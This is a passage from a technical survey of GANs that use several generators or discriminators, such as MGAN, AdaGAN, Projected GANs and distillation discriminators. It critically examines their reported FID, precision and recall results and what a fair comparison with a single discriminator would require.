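On CIFAR-10, MGAN with ten generators had an Inception score of 8.33 ± 0.10, compared with 7.15 for D2GAN and 6.40 for DCGAN. It also had the highest score in the comparison on STL-10. On ImageNet, it scored 9.32 ± 0.10, barely ahead of denoising feature matching at 9.18 ± 0.13. Hoang and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers.

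It is unclear how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the diversity term. Hoang and colleagues set β to only 0.01 there, so the term could contribute at most 0.023, while 2 · JSD can reach 1.39. They saw no significant difference in Inception score as β varied, although the images got worse when β was very low or very high.

A change to the generators' batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit within a batch, may have contributed. During training, up to 45% of the generators' units became inactive, apparently because the learned offsets drifted below zero. Fixing the offsets at zero improved the results significantly. Hoang and colleagues observed the same fault in DCGAN, but they took the DCGAN score in their table from earlier work and report no results for a single-generator model with the fix.

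The Inception score is also weak evidence in itself, because generators with a different type of unit scored well but produced unrecognisable images.

The samples from each generator are better evidence of specialisation. By epoch 20 on CIFAR-10, the generators had begun to produce different kinds of object. One made ships, one made cars and trucks, one made horses, and two made birds and aeroplanes. Cats and dogs were divided by pose, so that one generator made whole animals and another made portraits. These divisions do not always follow the ten classes, which is consistent with the objective having many equally good solutions.

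Although MGAN's generators specialised, the seventh of the ten had collapsed by epoch 250. The mixing weights are fixed, so the mixture would still draw a tenth of its samples from that generator.

Ten generators did better than four, but 32 generators on ImageNet did not do considerably better than ten. The 32-generator test also differed in that Hoang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the generators' first layers, because each generator contributed only four samples to a batch, too few for the normalisation to work well.

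MGAN needs few extra parameters because its generators share every layer except the first, and its classifier shares every layer except the last with the discriminator. The mixture therefore resembles a single generator with an extra discrete input, like the code that *Domain Partitioning Network* gives its generator. If such an input is enough to separate the modes, the benefit of the mixture comes from choosing a generator at random and requires little extra capacity.

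### Identifying the generator without rewarding it

MAD-GAN, introduced in *Multi-Agent Diverse Generative Adversarial Networks* (Ghosh, Kulharia and colleagues, 2017), uses one network for both of MGAN's tasks. Its discriminator has K + 1 outputs, one for each of the K generators and one for real data, and learns to identify each sample's source. The generators use the ordinary GAN loss, which depends only on the output for real data.

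This difference from MGAN matters in theory. With equal weights, the optimal output for real data is

D_real(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + K · p_mix(x))

This formula contains the mixture's density but none of the individual p_k. Generators that divide the modes among themselves therefore have the same loss as identical generators that each cover all of them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that identical generators also reach the optimum, but argue that this is very unlikely in practice. The generators start from different random weights, and even slight differences let the discriminator tell them apart and send them different gradients. If so, the diversity comes from how training proceeds, since the objective does not require it.

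Ghosh and colleagues compared MAD-GAN with a version that has several generators but an ordinary discriminator. One test used a one-dimensional dataset with five clusters, for which MAD-GAN had four generators. The other was Stacked MNIST with deliberately weak networks, for which it had three:

| Method | Five clusters, KL divergence | Stacked MNIST, modes | Stacked MNIST, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
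| DCGAN | 0.322 | 712 | 2.15 |
| WGAN | 0.614 | 868 | 1.02 |
| Several generators, no identification | 0.526 | 700 | 3.40 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.145 | 890 | 0.91 |

Without identification, several generators did worse than DCGAN's single generator on all three measures. Adding identification made a large difference, although the comparison on the five clusters was not quite fair because each MAD-GAN batch contained 128 samples from every generator, while the version without identification had 128 generated samples in total.

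On Stacked MNIST, MAD-GAN found 890 modes, only 22 more than the best single generator, WGAN, whose critic estimates the Wasserstein distance. MAD-GAN's divergence of 0.91 corresponds to an even spread over about 400 modes, so many of the 890 must have been rare in its samples.

The results also varied erratically with the number of generators. In another test on the five clusters, the KL divergence was 0.57 with one generator, 0.42 with two, 0.71 with three, 0.28 with four, 0.88 with five and 0.29 with six. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that four generators are enough for this dataset, because one of them can cover the two clusters that overlap. With five or more, several generators covered the overlapping pair, and weighting them equally produced extra peaks there. These peaks may explain the high divergence with five generators, but not the low divergence with six.

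They judged the diversity of generated photographs by eye. Three generators without shared layers, trained on a mixed collection of forests, icebergs, bedrooms and other scenes, learned without labels to produce different scenes: one produced forests, another icebergs and the third bedrooms.

### Training each generator on what the others missed

AdaGAN adds generators one at a time. It trains an ordinary GAN first, then gives more weight to the real examples that the GAN rarely produces, and trains the next GAN on the reweighted data. The idea comes from boosting, which combines weak classifiers by training each new one with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

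To find the weights, AdaGAN trains a discriminator between the real data and the current mixture. Its score D gives an estimate of p_mix/p_data, namely (1 − D)/D. If the new generator will have weight β in the mixture (a different β from MGAN's), each of the N training examples gets the weight

w_i = (1/(Nβ)) · max( 0, λ − (1 − β)(1 − D(x_i))/D(x_i) )

The number λ makes the weights add up to 1. An example that the mixture already produces often enough gets a weight of zero.

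Suppose the first GAN is model M and β = ½. The optimal discriminator's scores then give an estimated ratio of 2 on A and 0 on B. With λ = 1, every example on A gets a weight of zero. The next GAN trains only on B, and an equal mixture of the two GANs matches the data. Reweighting thus directly addresses the main weakness of the ordinary generator loss, in which a missing mode never appears.

Adding generators can dilute bad samples but not remove them. If the first GAN is model J, a perfect second generator with β = ½ reduces the share of bad samples from half to a quarter, and a real one would add bad samples of its own. *AdaGAN* proves that one more component can make the mixture match the data exactly only if the existing mixture's density, scaled by 1 − β, does not exceed the data's density anywhere.

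In theory, each perfect new component multiplies the divergence from the data by at most 1 − β. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, an imperfect component is also guaranteed to help if its divergence from its target is less than β/4 times the mixture's current divergence from the data. With β = 0.1, the limit is 2.5% of the current divergence, which is demanding for a GAN. A milder condition also guarantees progress, but it requires β to be larger than the share of the data that the mixture misses entirely.

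The experiments measured how much of the data fell inside the region that holds 95% of the model's samples. The table gives the median over 35 runs on two-dimensional Gaussian clusters:

| Method | Coverage, 5 clusters | Coverage, 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One GAN | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Best of ten GANs | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ten GANs trained independently and pooled | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ten GANs, each new one trained on the half of the data that the last discriminator scored highest | 0.99 | 1.00 |
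| AdaGAN with ten GANs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Combining independent GANs that differed only in their random starting points gave about 70% of AdaGAN's gain over one GAN. Choosing the best of ten gave much less, so the benefit came from combining the generators, not just from more attempts. The simpler rule for choosing data almost matched AdaGAN here but often failed with other settings.

This measure does not capture quality, since a model that scattered samples everywhere would also cover the data. On MNIST, *AdaGAN* reports no score for coverage or quality. But the reweighting emphasized digits with thick, thin, vertical or slanted strokes in different rounds, so it also responded to low variety within a mode.

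Hoang and colleagues objected that boosting assumes a single GAN can already produce good images of some modes, which was not true of GANs trained on ImageNet in 2017. This objection is weaker now that GANs such as the one by Hyun, Lee and Heo produce good ImageNet images, but having to train the generators one after another is still a drawback.

### Mixtures on both sides

MIX+GAN combines several generators with several discriminators. In theory, a large enough mixture of generators can reach an approximate equilibrium with the discriminator, which a later section discusses. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, used this as motivation for a practical version with up to about five of each, as many as would fit in a GPU's memory. Every generator plays against every discriminator:

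objective = Σ_i Σ_j w_i v_j F(G_i, D_j)

F is the usual GAN objective for one pair, and w_i and v_j are the weights of the generators and discriminators. Unlike MGAN, MIX+GAN learns these weights during training.

The objective is linear in the generators' learned weights, so for fixed networks the best choice is to give all the weight to the generator with the lowest current loss. Arora, Ge and colleagues found that some components collapsed and lost their weight, and they added a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. No term rewards the generators for differing from one another. The objective is also linear in the discriminators' weights, so training moves weight towards the discriminator that best separates real from generated samples, similar to the maximum rule in GMAN.

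On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five DCGAN generators and five discriminators had an Inception score of 7.72 ± 0.09, compared with 7.16 ± 0.10 for a single pair. To test whether extra capacity explained the gain, Arora, Ge and colleagues trained a single DCGAN with about five times as many parameters, trying 27 combinations of settings. It scored 7.34 ± 0.07, so size accounted for about a third of the gain. With WGAN, the mixture raised the score from 3.82 to 4.04.

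The capacity test makes this result stronger evidence than MGAN's higher score, but it does not separate the effect of the extra generators from that of the extra discriminators. It also does not measure coverage, and a mixture of DCGANs did no better than a single DCGAN in Arora and Zhang's birthday-paradox test. Unlike MGAN, the DCGANs in the CIFAR-10 comparison trained with class labels.

### Pooling GANs trained separately

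The simplest mixture combines GANs after training them separately. Tronchin, Löfstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Mode*, trained 22 types of GAN on each of three small medical datasets: chest X-rays for pneumonia, breast ultrasound images, and chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They saved each GAN at five points in its training, which gave 110 generators per dataset. They reasoned that the instability of adversarial training, which makes a single GAN unreliable, might also lead a generator to cover different modes at different stages of the same run.

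To choose members for a mixture, they searched for sets of generators that met two goals:

- The pooled images should be close to the real ones, as measured by the harmonic mean of density and coverage.
- The generators' outputs should be as unlike one another as possible, according to the same measure.

They chose the set closest to the real data from those with the best compromises. It contained 38 generators for pneumonia, 32 for ultrasound and 30 for COVID-19.

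They also trained an image classifier on synthetic images from each source and tested it on real ones, using a score that allows for unequal class sizes. Each cell of the table gives density, coverage and the classifier's score:

| Source of images | Pneumonia | Ultrasound | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single GAN | 0.232 / 0.292 / 0.854 | 0.692 / 0.769 / 0.707 | 0.031 / 0.071 / 0.588 |
| Average single GAN | 0.721 / 0.460 / 0.652 | 0.206 / 0.240 / 0.407 | 0.002 / 0.000 / 0.339 |
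| All 110 generators | 0.721 / 1.000 / 0.823 | 0.546 / 1.000 / 0.714 | 0.002 / 0.122 / 0.487 |
| Selected generators | 0.886 / 1.000 / 0.867 | 0.780 / 1.000 / 0.755 | 0.005 / 0.117 / 0.573 |

Pooling all 110 generators gave higher coverage than the best single GAN on every dataset, but lower density, and so lower sample quality, on ultrasound and COVID-19. Selecting among the generators then raised density above that of the best single GAN on pneumonia and ultrasound without any loss of coverage. Selection needs some good generators to choose from, and on COVID-19 it raised density only from 0.002 to 0.005, still below the best single GAN's 0.031.

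Density is an average over generated samples, so a pool with equal shares should have the average density of its members. The pneumonia and COVID-19 results fit this exactly. On ultrasound, the pool's density of 0.546 is far above the average of 0.206, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. The paper's text describes a fall in density on ultrasound, which contradicts its table.

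The density and coverage results also favour the selected mixtures, because Tronchin and colleagues selected them using the same two measures. The classifier is a more independent test. Selected mixtures beat the best single GAN on two of the three datasets, even though that GAN was chosen using the classifier's scores on the test images. A classifier trained on real images scored 0.822 for pneumonia, 0.817 for ultrasound and 0.607 for COVID-19, and training on synthetic images did better than this only for pneumonia.

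Much smaller mixtures did nearly as well as the full selections of 30 to 38 generators. The search started from six randomly chosen types of GAN, with five saved stages each, and selected nine generators for pneumonia, seven for ultrasound and six for COVID-19. The classifier scored 0.860, 0.735 and 0.570 respectively. Each generator had trained against its own single discriminator, so a mixture can cover the modes well without multiple discriminators per generator.

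### Populations that end with one generator

Training many generators does not always produce a mixture. *Multi-population GAN Training* (Casas and Toutouh, 2025) compared ways of evolving populations of three, five or seven generators and as many discriminators. Each evolutionary method selects promising networks, copies them as offspring, pairs generators with discriminators at random, trains each pair for five epochs, and then chooses which networks survive. The baseline was a fixed population with random pairing but no selection, which resembles the discriminator swapping in *Generative Adversarial Parallelization*.

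On two-dimensional clusters, with 30 runs per setting, replacing all the parents with offspring in every generation gave the best results. Keeping the best networks from parents and offspring combined did worse, and larger populations did not improve its results. Casas and Toutouh attribute this to a loss of diversity, since a few networks that do well early can take over the population. Full replacement also did best overall when they included tests on MNIST digits.

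Part of that advantage may come from extra training. Casas and Toutouh set the total number of training epochs to 250 times the number of offspring per generation, so every run lasted 50 generations and training increased in proportion to the number of offspring. Runs with a population of seven had seven to 14 offspring per generation under full replacement, but one to seven when parents could survive. Only the runs with seven offspring received equal training under both schemes.

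All the methods, including the baseline, keep only the best generator at the end. That generator may have benefited from training against many discriminators, but it still has to cover every cluster by itself, along with any bridges between clusters that this requires. Sampling at random from the whole final population would have required no further training, and would have shown whether the discarded generators covered anything that the selected one missed.

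## Pretrained networks as discriminators

Networks pretrained for tasks such as classifying photographs or matching images to captions can give an ensemble the variety it needs, because each extracts different features from an image. To use one as a discriminator, researchers freeze its weights and train a small network on top, called a head, to distinguish real images from generated ones using those features.

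Freezing also limits overfitting. A discriminator trained from scratch on 1,000 images can memorise them, which makes its scores a poor measure of realism. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a test on 1,000 faces, a head on frozen features recognised unfamiliar real faces more accurately than StyleGAN2-ADA's usual discriminator.

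### Choosing networks from a bank

Kumari and colleagues collected eight pretrained networks. They include CLIP, which matches images with captions, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, and two networks that learned features without labels, DINO and MoBY. The others detect objects, segment scenes, label the parts of a face, or estimate the orientation of its surfaces. The bank excludes Inception because FID uses its features. Training has four steps:

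1. Train a StyleGAN2 generator with its ordinary discriminator.
2. For each network in the bank, train a linear classifier on its features to separate real images from the generator's, and measure its accuracy on held-out images.
3. Add the network with the highest accuracy to the ensemble, with its own head, and continue training. The generator minimises the sum of the losses from the ordinary discriminator and all the heads.
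4. After a fixed amount of training, go back to the best generator so far and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining networks.

The selection rule favours the network whose features best reveal the generator's current faults. As the earlier single-point argument showed, minimising a plain sum of losses does not require varied samples, so any gain in coverage must come from how training proceeds.

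The table shows the effect of adding networks. Each cell gives FID, precision and recall, measured against the full dataset:

| Pretrained networks | Faces, 1,000 images | Cats, 1,000 images | Cats, 1.6 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.57 / 0.675 / 0.088 | 41.14 / 0.468 / 0.012 | 6.86 / 0.606 / 0.318 |
| One | 11.43 / 0.719 / 0.139 | 15.49 / 0.653 / 0.033 | 4.61 / 0.626 / 0.341 |
| Two | 10.39 / 0.740 / 0.139 | 12.90 / 0.627 / 0.053 | 4.19 / 0.608 / 0.355 |
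| Three | 10.58 / 0.694 / 0.173 | 12.19 / 0.624 / 0.058 | 3.98 / 0.598 / 0.381 |

The first network accounts for about 90% of the fall in FID with 1,000 images and 78% with the full set of cats. It accounts for much less of the rise in recall: 60% for faces, 46% for the small set of cats and 37% for the full set. Adding the first network raised both precision and recall in all three columns. Going from one network to three raised recall again but lowered precision, so the later networks seem to trade a little quality for coverage.

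Recall also rose with each added network on AFHQ, a set of animal photographs with about 5,000 images per category. For dogs it went from 0.47 to 0.54, then 0.58 and 0.60, and for wild animals from 0.14 to 0.18, then 0.24 and 0.29.

The paper's best-known result is that a model trained on 10,000 cat photographs matched the FID of a StyleGAN2 trained on 1.6 million. Both scored 6.86, with almost the same precision. But the model trained on 10,000 photographs had a recall of 0.203, compared with 0.318 for the StyleGAN2, so it covered less of the data's variety despite the equal FID.

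The benefit shrinks when data are plentiful. With three pretrained networks as discriminators, the FID of a class-conditional BigGAN fell from 27.81 to 13.11 on a tenth of CIFAR-10, but only from 10.09 to 8.75 on the full dataset. On the full set of FFHQ faces, StyleGAN2's FID rose slightly, from 2.98 to 3.09.

### How much comes from pretraining

Kumari and colleagues also tested simpler additions to StyleGAN2-ADA, using 1,000 training images. The table gives FIDs:

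| Addition | Faces | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.57 | 41.14 |
| Longer training | 19.07 | 39.36 |
| Second discriminator trained from scratch | 17.59 | 37.01 |
| Frozen network with CLIP's design but random weights | 19.10 | 33.77 |
| Frozen CLIP | 11.63 | 15.49 |

A second ordinary discriminator helped slightly, and frozen CLIP helped far more. The version with random weights shows that this larger gain came mainly from CLIP's pretraining on other data, not its architecture. CLIP also had to stay frozen, because FID rose to twice the baseline when its weights were trained.

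The choice of networks mattered as much as their number. Three networks chosen for the lowest accuracy in step 2 gave FIDs of 13.88 for faces and 17.66 for cats, both worse than with the single best network. Three networks chosen at random gave 11.92 and 14.28. The gains from the second and third networks may be slightly inflated, because each addition came with more training and the tables include no run with one pretrained network that lasted as long as the runs with three.

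The ordinary discriminator was still necessary, because training diverged with only pretrained networks as discriminators. The method also needs up to 4.5 gigabytes more memory than StyleGAN2, which used 10.5 gigabytes at the same resolution.

### Several layers of one network

Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, built an ensemble of discriminators on one frozen network, an EfficientNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each discriminator receives the network's features from one of four depths. The shallowest layer captures fine detail on a 64 × 64 grid, and the deepest captures larger content on an 8 × 8 grid. The generator minimises the sum of the four losses. Other rules for combining the losses, such as GMAN's softmax and the hypervolume loss, did not improve on the sum.

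In theory, the generator reaches its optimum when the real and generated features have the same distribution at every layer. Because the network computes its deeper features from its shallower ones, a match at the first layer guarantees a match at the rest, so the three discriminators on the deeper layers would add nothing if the first were perfect.

In practice, however, a discriminator may rely on a few prominent features and ignore the others. Projected GANs counter this by mixing the features with random weights that stay fixed during training. Cross-channel mixing replaces each feature channel with a random combination of all the channels in its layer. Cross-scale mixing then combines features from deeper layers with those from shallower ones.

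To see how many discriminators were useful, Sauer and colleagues trained briefly on photographs of churches. The table gives FID as a fraction of the FID with an ordinary discriminator, so values above 1 are worse:

| Discriminators | No mixing | Channels mixed | Channels and scales mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on the first layer | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Two, on the first two layers | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
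| Three, on the first three | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Four, on all layers | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| One, taking in all four layers | 2.73 | 4.77 | 2.13 |

Without mixing, adding a third and fourth discriminator made FID worse. With both kinds of mixing, every extra discriminator improved it, although the first alone reduced FID by 56% from the baseline, compared with 76% for all four. A single discriminator given all four layers performed very badly, so using separate discriminators does seem to matter here. The comparison does not include several discriminators on the same layer with different random mixing, which would have separated the effect of the number of discriminators from the effect of layer depth.

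Adding a discriminator on the original image always made Projected GANs worse, in contrast to Kumari's results. The two systems differ in their generators, their mixing and their pretrained networks, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

Better classification accuracy did not make a pretrained network a better discriminator. After longer training on church images, the small EfficientNet gave an FID of 1.65, while a large vision transformer that is far more accurate on ImageNet gave 12.38.

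### Speed, precision and recall

Projected GANs train quickly. On images of churches, StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 3.39 after its discriminator had processed 88 million real images. A Projected GAN beat that score after 1.1 million, which took less than three hours instead of five days on the same hardware.

The next table compares models trained on up to 10 million images. Projected GAN uses the generator design of FastGAN, with twice as many channels, so FastGAN is the closest baseline. Each cell gives FID, precision and recall:

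| Dataset | StyleGAN2-ADA | FastGAN | Projected GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 7.32 / 0.669 / 0.445 | 12.69 / 0.716 / 0.184 | 3.08 / 0.654 / 0.464 |
| Bedrooms | 11.53 / 0.429 / 0.202 | 8.24 / 0.602 / 0.189 | 1.52 / 0.614 / 0.346 |
| Churches | 5.85 / 0.565 / 0.416 | 8.43 / 0.645 / 0.207 | 1.59 / 0.612 / 0.438 |
| Street scenes | 8.35 / 0.649 / 0.146 | 8.78 / 0.557 / 0.227 | 3.41 / 0.619 / 0.361 |

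Projected GAN had higher recall than FastGAN on all four datasets. Its precision was higher on bedrooms and street scenes but lower on faces and churches. Sauer and colleagues conclude that FID improved mainly because the samples were more diverse, and these figures support that conclusion. Some of the small datasets are exceptions. On 1,360 photographs of flowers, Projected GAN had a much better FID than FastGAN but lower recall (0.058 compared with 0.100).

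### The objection to FID

An ensemble that learns from ImageNet features has an advantage when the metric also uses ImageNet features. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a discriminator can lead the generator to reproduce features the Inception classifier responds to, which lowers FID without improving the images.

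The features in FID are only one linear layer away from Inception's scores for the ImageNet classes, which do not include faces or people. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face, where the classifier detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

They then tested how far they could lower FID without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, optimised a weight for each image to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images according to the weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but the new set did not look clearly better, and visible faults were about equally common in images with high and low weights. CLIP-FID, the same distance computed with CLIP's features, fell only from 2.76 to 2.64. A two-thirds drop in FID can therefore come almost entirely from matching the frequencies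 of ImageNet features more closely.

A direct test of pretrained discriminators compared a Projected GAN with a StyleGAN2 that had similar FID and recall on faces. The Projected GAN's faces were much more distorted, and StyleGAN2's CLIP-FID was about 40% lower.

Sauer and colleagues had already found similar evidence in a human study. Its 28 participants compared sheets of nine images, some of them real. For faces, StyleGAN2-ADA had 32% of the wins for fidelity and Projected GAN had 5%, even though Projected GAN's FID was less than half of StyleGAN2-ADA's. StyleGAN2-ADA also had more of the wins for diversity, 24% to 12%, although nine images are too few to judge coverage well. Across all ten datasets, however, participants favoured Projected GAN over StyleGAN2-ADA for both fidelity and diversity.

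### Replies with other features

Both groups that built the ensembles have partial answers. Sauer and colleagues reported CLIP-FID from the beginning, and Projected GAN beat StyleGAN2-ADA on it too, though usually by less:

| Dataset | Fall in FID | Fall in CLIP-FID |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 87% | 72% |
| Faces | 58% | 27% |
| Churches | 73% | 14% |

Percentages from different feature spaces are only roughly comparable, but the gap on churches is large enough to suggest that most of the apparent gain was specific to ImageNet features. Most of the gain on bedrooms was probably real. The result for faces seems to contradict the comparison by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, but they matched the two models on FID, while in Sauer's test both models stopped training at 10 million images, before StyleGAN2 had reached its best.

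In a later version of their paper, Kumari and colleagues added SwAV-FID, which uses a network trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. With 1,000 training images, three pretrained discriminators lowered SwAV-FID from 4.15 to 1.18 for faces and from 10.33 to 3.27 for cats. CLIP-FID would have been a poor measure of this method, since CLIP is often one of the discriminators.

They also showed people pairs of images and asked which was more realistic. People chose the ensemble's image 63.5% of the time for cats and 60.5% for churches, but only 53.8% for faces, where FID had nearly halved. The ensemble therefore did improve quality, but for faces the improvement was much smaller than one would expect from FID.

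The evidence on coverage is harder to defend, because the usual precision and recall metrics also depend on an ImageNet classifier's features. *Exploiting Pre-trained Feature Networks for Generative Adversarial Networks in Audio-domain Loop Generation* (2022) provides an independent test by applying projected training to drum and synthesiser loops. Training converged in about two hours instead of ten, but density and coverage were lower than for an ordinary StyleGAN2, possibly because fixed features do not capture the whole distribution.

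### Discriminator heads for fast diffusion models

Since 2024, similar ensembles have become common in distillation, which trains a generator (the student) to do in one or a few steps what a diffusion model (the teacher) does in many. The student can be trained with an adversarial loss, like any GAN generator. The discriminator is often a set of heads on a frozen network, which may be the teacher itself.

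*NitroFusion* keeps a large pool of heads on a frozen diffusion encoder. It adds noise to the images before they reach the heads, and each group of heads handles one noise level. Every update uses a random selection of heads, so the method combines the random feedback of Dropout-GAN with specialisation by noise level. Its successor, *NitroFusion2* (2026), uses pools of only three heads, draws one at random for each step, and periodically resets their weights to reduce overfitting. *Uni-DAD* (2025) puts a head on every encoder block and sums their losses, which is meant to prevent mode collapse with ten or fewer training images.

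Some evidence suggests that different noise levels pose different problems for a discriminator. In *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one-step ImageNet generators with an adversarial loss alone. FID was 2.43 when training covered all noise levels and 9.98 when it left out the lowest 30%. Leaving out the highest 30% made training fail. Their explanation is that heavy noise makes real and generated images indistinguishable, while very light noise lets the discriminator overfit and the generator collapse.

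The type of discriminator head also matters. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) used only a GAN loss to turn a pretrained diffusion network into a one-step CIFAR-10 generator. A VGG-16 discriminator gave an FID of 4.04, and two different multi-scale discriminators gave 3.49 and 2.21. Discriminators that were too strict or too weak led to collapse.

ROAD, Li and colleagues' one-step method, adapts Projected GANs to large text-to-image models. Its discriminator heads take randomly mixed features from four depths of a frozen DINOv3 network. When the mixing stayed fixed, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly worsened. The discriminator had come to depend on that particular mixing. It separated real from generated images by a margin of about 5.0 with the mixing it had trained on, but by about 0 with a newly drawn one.

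Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. The generator is therefore trained against many random views one after another, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues use many random projections at once. A better gradient penalty brought FID down to 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the many-step teacher and 20.80 for a NitroFusion model. The main results measure image quality and agreement with the prompt but not recall or variety, so they do not show whether the changing views improved coverage.

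### What happens to diversity

A model can have a good FID even if its images for a single prompt have lost variety. According to *STRIDE* (2026), the three main kinds of distillation (adversarial, consistency-based and score-based) all reduce this variety. Score distillation usually minimises reverse KL, and the well-known method DMD2 adds a GAN discriminator to counter the resulting mode collapse.

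Two later papers criticize that remedy as incomplete. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) argues that the GAN loss only counterbalances reverse KL, without removing its preference for a few modes. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) points out that real data affect the student only indirectly, through the discriminator. Goodfellow made the same observation about ordinary GANs ten years earlier.

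Peng and colleagues' full method also combines score distillation with an adversarial loss from a frozen-teacher discriminator, and it reached an FID of 1.39 on ImageNet with one-step generation. They describe how the effect of guidance compounds during distillation, and they add a latent mode seeking loss to balance quality against diversity.

Generating an image in one step does not necessarily reduce coverage. The one-step ImageNet generators in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) had precision between 0.76 and 0.82 and recall between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with precision of 0.78 and recall of 0.62 for a multi-step model.

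*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) traced a student's loss of variety to its first step. The experiment used a four-step version of the image generator SD3-Medium and let the teacher perform the first step, leaving the student's other three steps unchanged. Diversity, measured with DINOv3 features, rose from 0.214 to 0.312, and it increased for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing only the first step gave 91% of the gain available from replacing more steps, with little change in how well images matched their prompts. If students trained with adversarial losses also lose variety at the first step, extra discriminator heads that judge only the finished image would correct the problem indirectly at best.

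## Whether one discriminator does as well

Most multi-discriminator GANs beat the single-discriminator baselines in the papers that introduce them. But extra discriminators also add parameters and computation per step, and sometimes make training steadier, any of which could explain a better score. A newer loss or a small change to the input can also improve a single discriminator, often with much less added computation.

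### What a fair comparison needs

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven kinds of GAN, all with one discriminator and nearly the same network design. For each method and dataset, they tried 100 random settings, then retrained the best one 50 times from different starting weights. Most methods reached similar FIDs with enough tuning, and none consistently beat the non-saturating loss. A worse method could overtake a better one if it had a larger tuning budget.

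A fair test of an ensemble would therefore need at least four things:

- **Equal computation.** If an ensemble takes five times as long per step, the single discriminator should get five times as many steps, or five runs to choose from.
- **Equal tuning.** The baseline should get as many trial settings as the ensemble.
- **Several random seeds.** On CIFAR-10, the best settings for the minimax loss still had a standard deviation of 3.6 FID points between runs in the study by Lucic and colleagues.
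- **Separate measures of coverage and quality.** A lower FID alone does not show which of them improved.

Few GAN papers come near this standard. *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023), which reports on more than 25,000 trained GANs, notes that much of the literature gives results for one seed and hand-tuned settings, with no tuning budget.

None of the ensemble papers discussed so far meets all four conditions. Arora, Ge and colleagues tried 27 settings of a single DCGAN about five times as large as usual, but they reported only the Inception score. The Forest-GAN comparison matched total parameters and measured precision and recall, but did not report the spread between runs. Mangalam and Garg also matched parameters but reported only FID. Albuquerque and colleagues averaged ten runs on Stacked MNIST but did not test a single discriminator of the same total size.

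Choi and Han measured precision and recall, and their MCL-GAN needs little extra computation, but they repeated few of their runs. They also chose the weight of the discriminators' balance loss based on the results it gave, and for GMAN they reported the best score among three variants. They had no such options to choose from for the single discriminator.

These partial tests do make one explanation less likely. In all three comparisons that matched or enlarged the single discriminator, the ensemble still won, so parameter count alone probably explains only a minority of the gain. (A wider discriminator may need different settings, though, and only Arora, Ge and colleagues are known to have searched for them.)

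Steadier training is harder to rule out as the reason for the gains. In Mangalam and Garg's tests, extra discriminators helped a plain ResNet GAN enormously but hardly helped SN-GAN, whose discriminator is already stabilised. BigGAN is a counterexample, a strong baseline that still improved by almost three FID points.

### What the extra discriminators cost

Choi and Han timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with the DCGAN architecture, using one Titan Xp graphics card and batches of 64:

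| Method | Discriminators | Seconds per iteration | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 1 | 0.039 | 1,443 |
| GMAN | 5 | 0.216 | 2,953 |
| GMAN | 10 | 0.437 | 5,513 |
| MCL-GAN | 5 | 0.041 | 1,443 |
| MCL-GAN | 10 | 0.043 | 1,445 |

With ten discriminators, GMAN takes 11.1 times as long per step as DCGAN. MCL-GAN takes 9% longer than DCGAN, because its discriminators share every layer except the last.

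For CIFAR-10, Choi and Han trained for 150 epochs, or about 117,000 steps with batches of this size. At the measured speeds, that would take 1.3 hours for DCGAN, 1.4 hours for MCL-GAN and 14.2 hours for GMAN. DCGAN could run about 1.3 million steps in those 14.2 hours.

Using all of those steps on one run might not help, since a DCGAN can deteriorate if it trains for too long. It would be more useful to divide them among 11 complete DCGAN runs with different settings and keep the best. That is only about a tenth of the search that Lucic and colleagues ran for each method, but far more tuning than most baselines get. GMAN's FID in this set-up was only 0.6 points better than the single discriminator's, so a modest search could plausibly have closed the gap.

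By the same timings, GMAN trains faster only when training is measured in iterations. Durugkar and colleagues found that five discriminators brought the generator's loss to a steady state in about half as many iterations. If each iteration takes 5.5 times as long, reaching that state takes 2.7 times as long. They also compared CIFAR-10 models after 24,000 iterations each, but DCGAN could complete about 131,000 iterations in the time GMAN with five discriminators needs for 24,000.

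These ratios probably make GMAN look somewhat worse than it should. Going from five discriminators to ten added 0.044 seconds for each extra one, which is longer than a whole DCGAN iteration, generator included. Some of that time is probably due to the particular software. Durugkar and colleagues also made some of their discriminators smaller than the base network. Separate discriminators could run in parallel on several machines, which would save time but not computation.

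### Showing the discriminator several samples at once

A discriminator that scores one image at a time cannot detect that the generator keeps producing the same image, except by learning over many updates to reject it. PacGAN addresses this by "packing" m samples, either all real or all generated, into one input, which the discriminator gives a single score. This requires enlarging only the discriminator's input layer.

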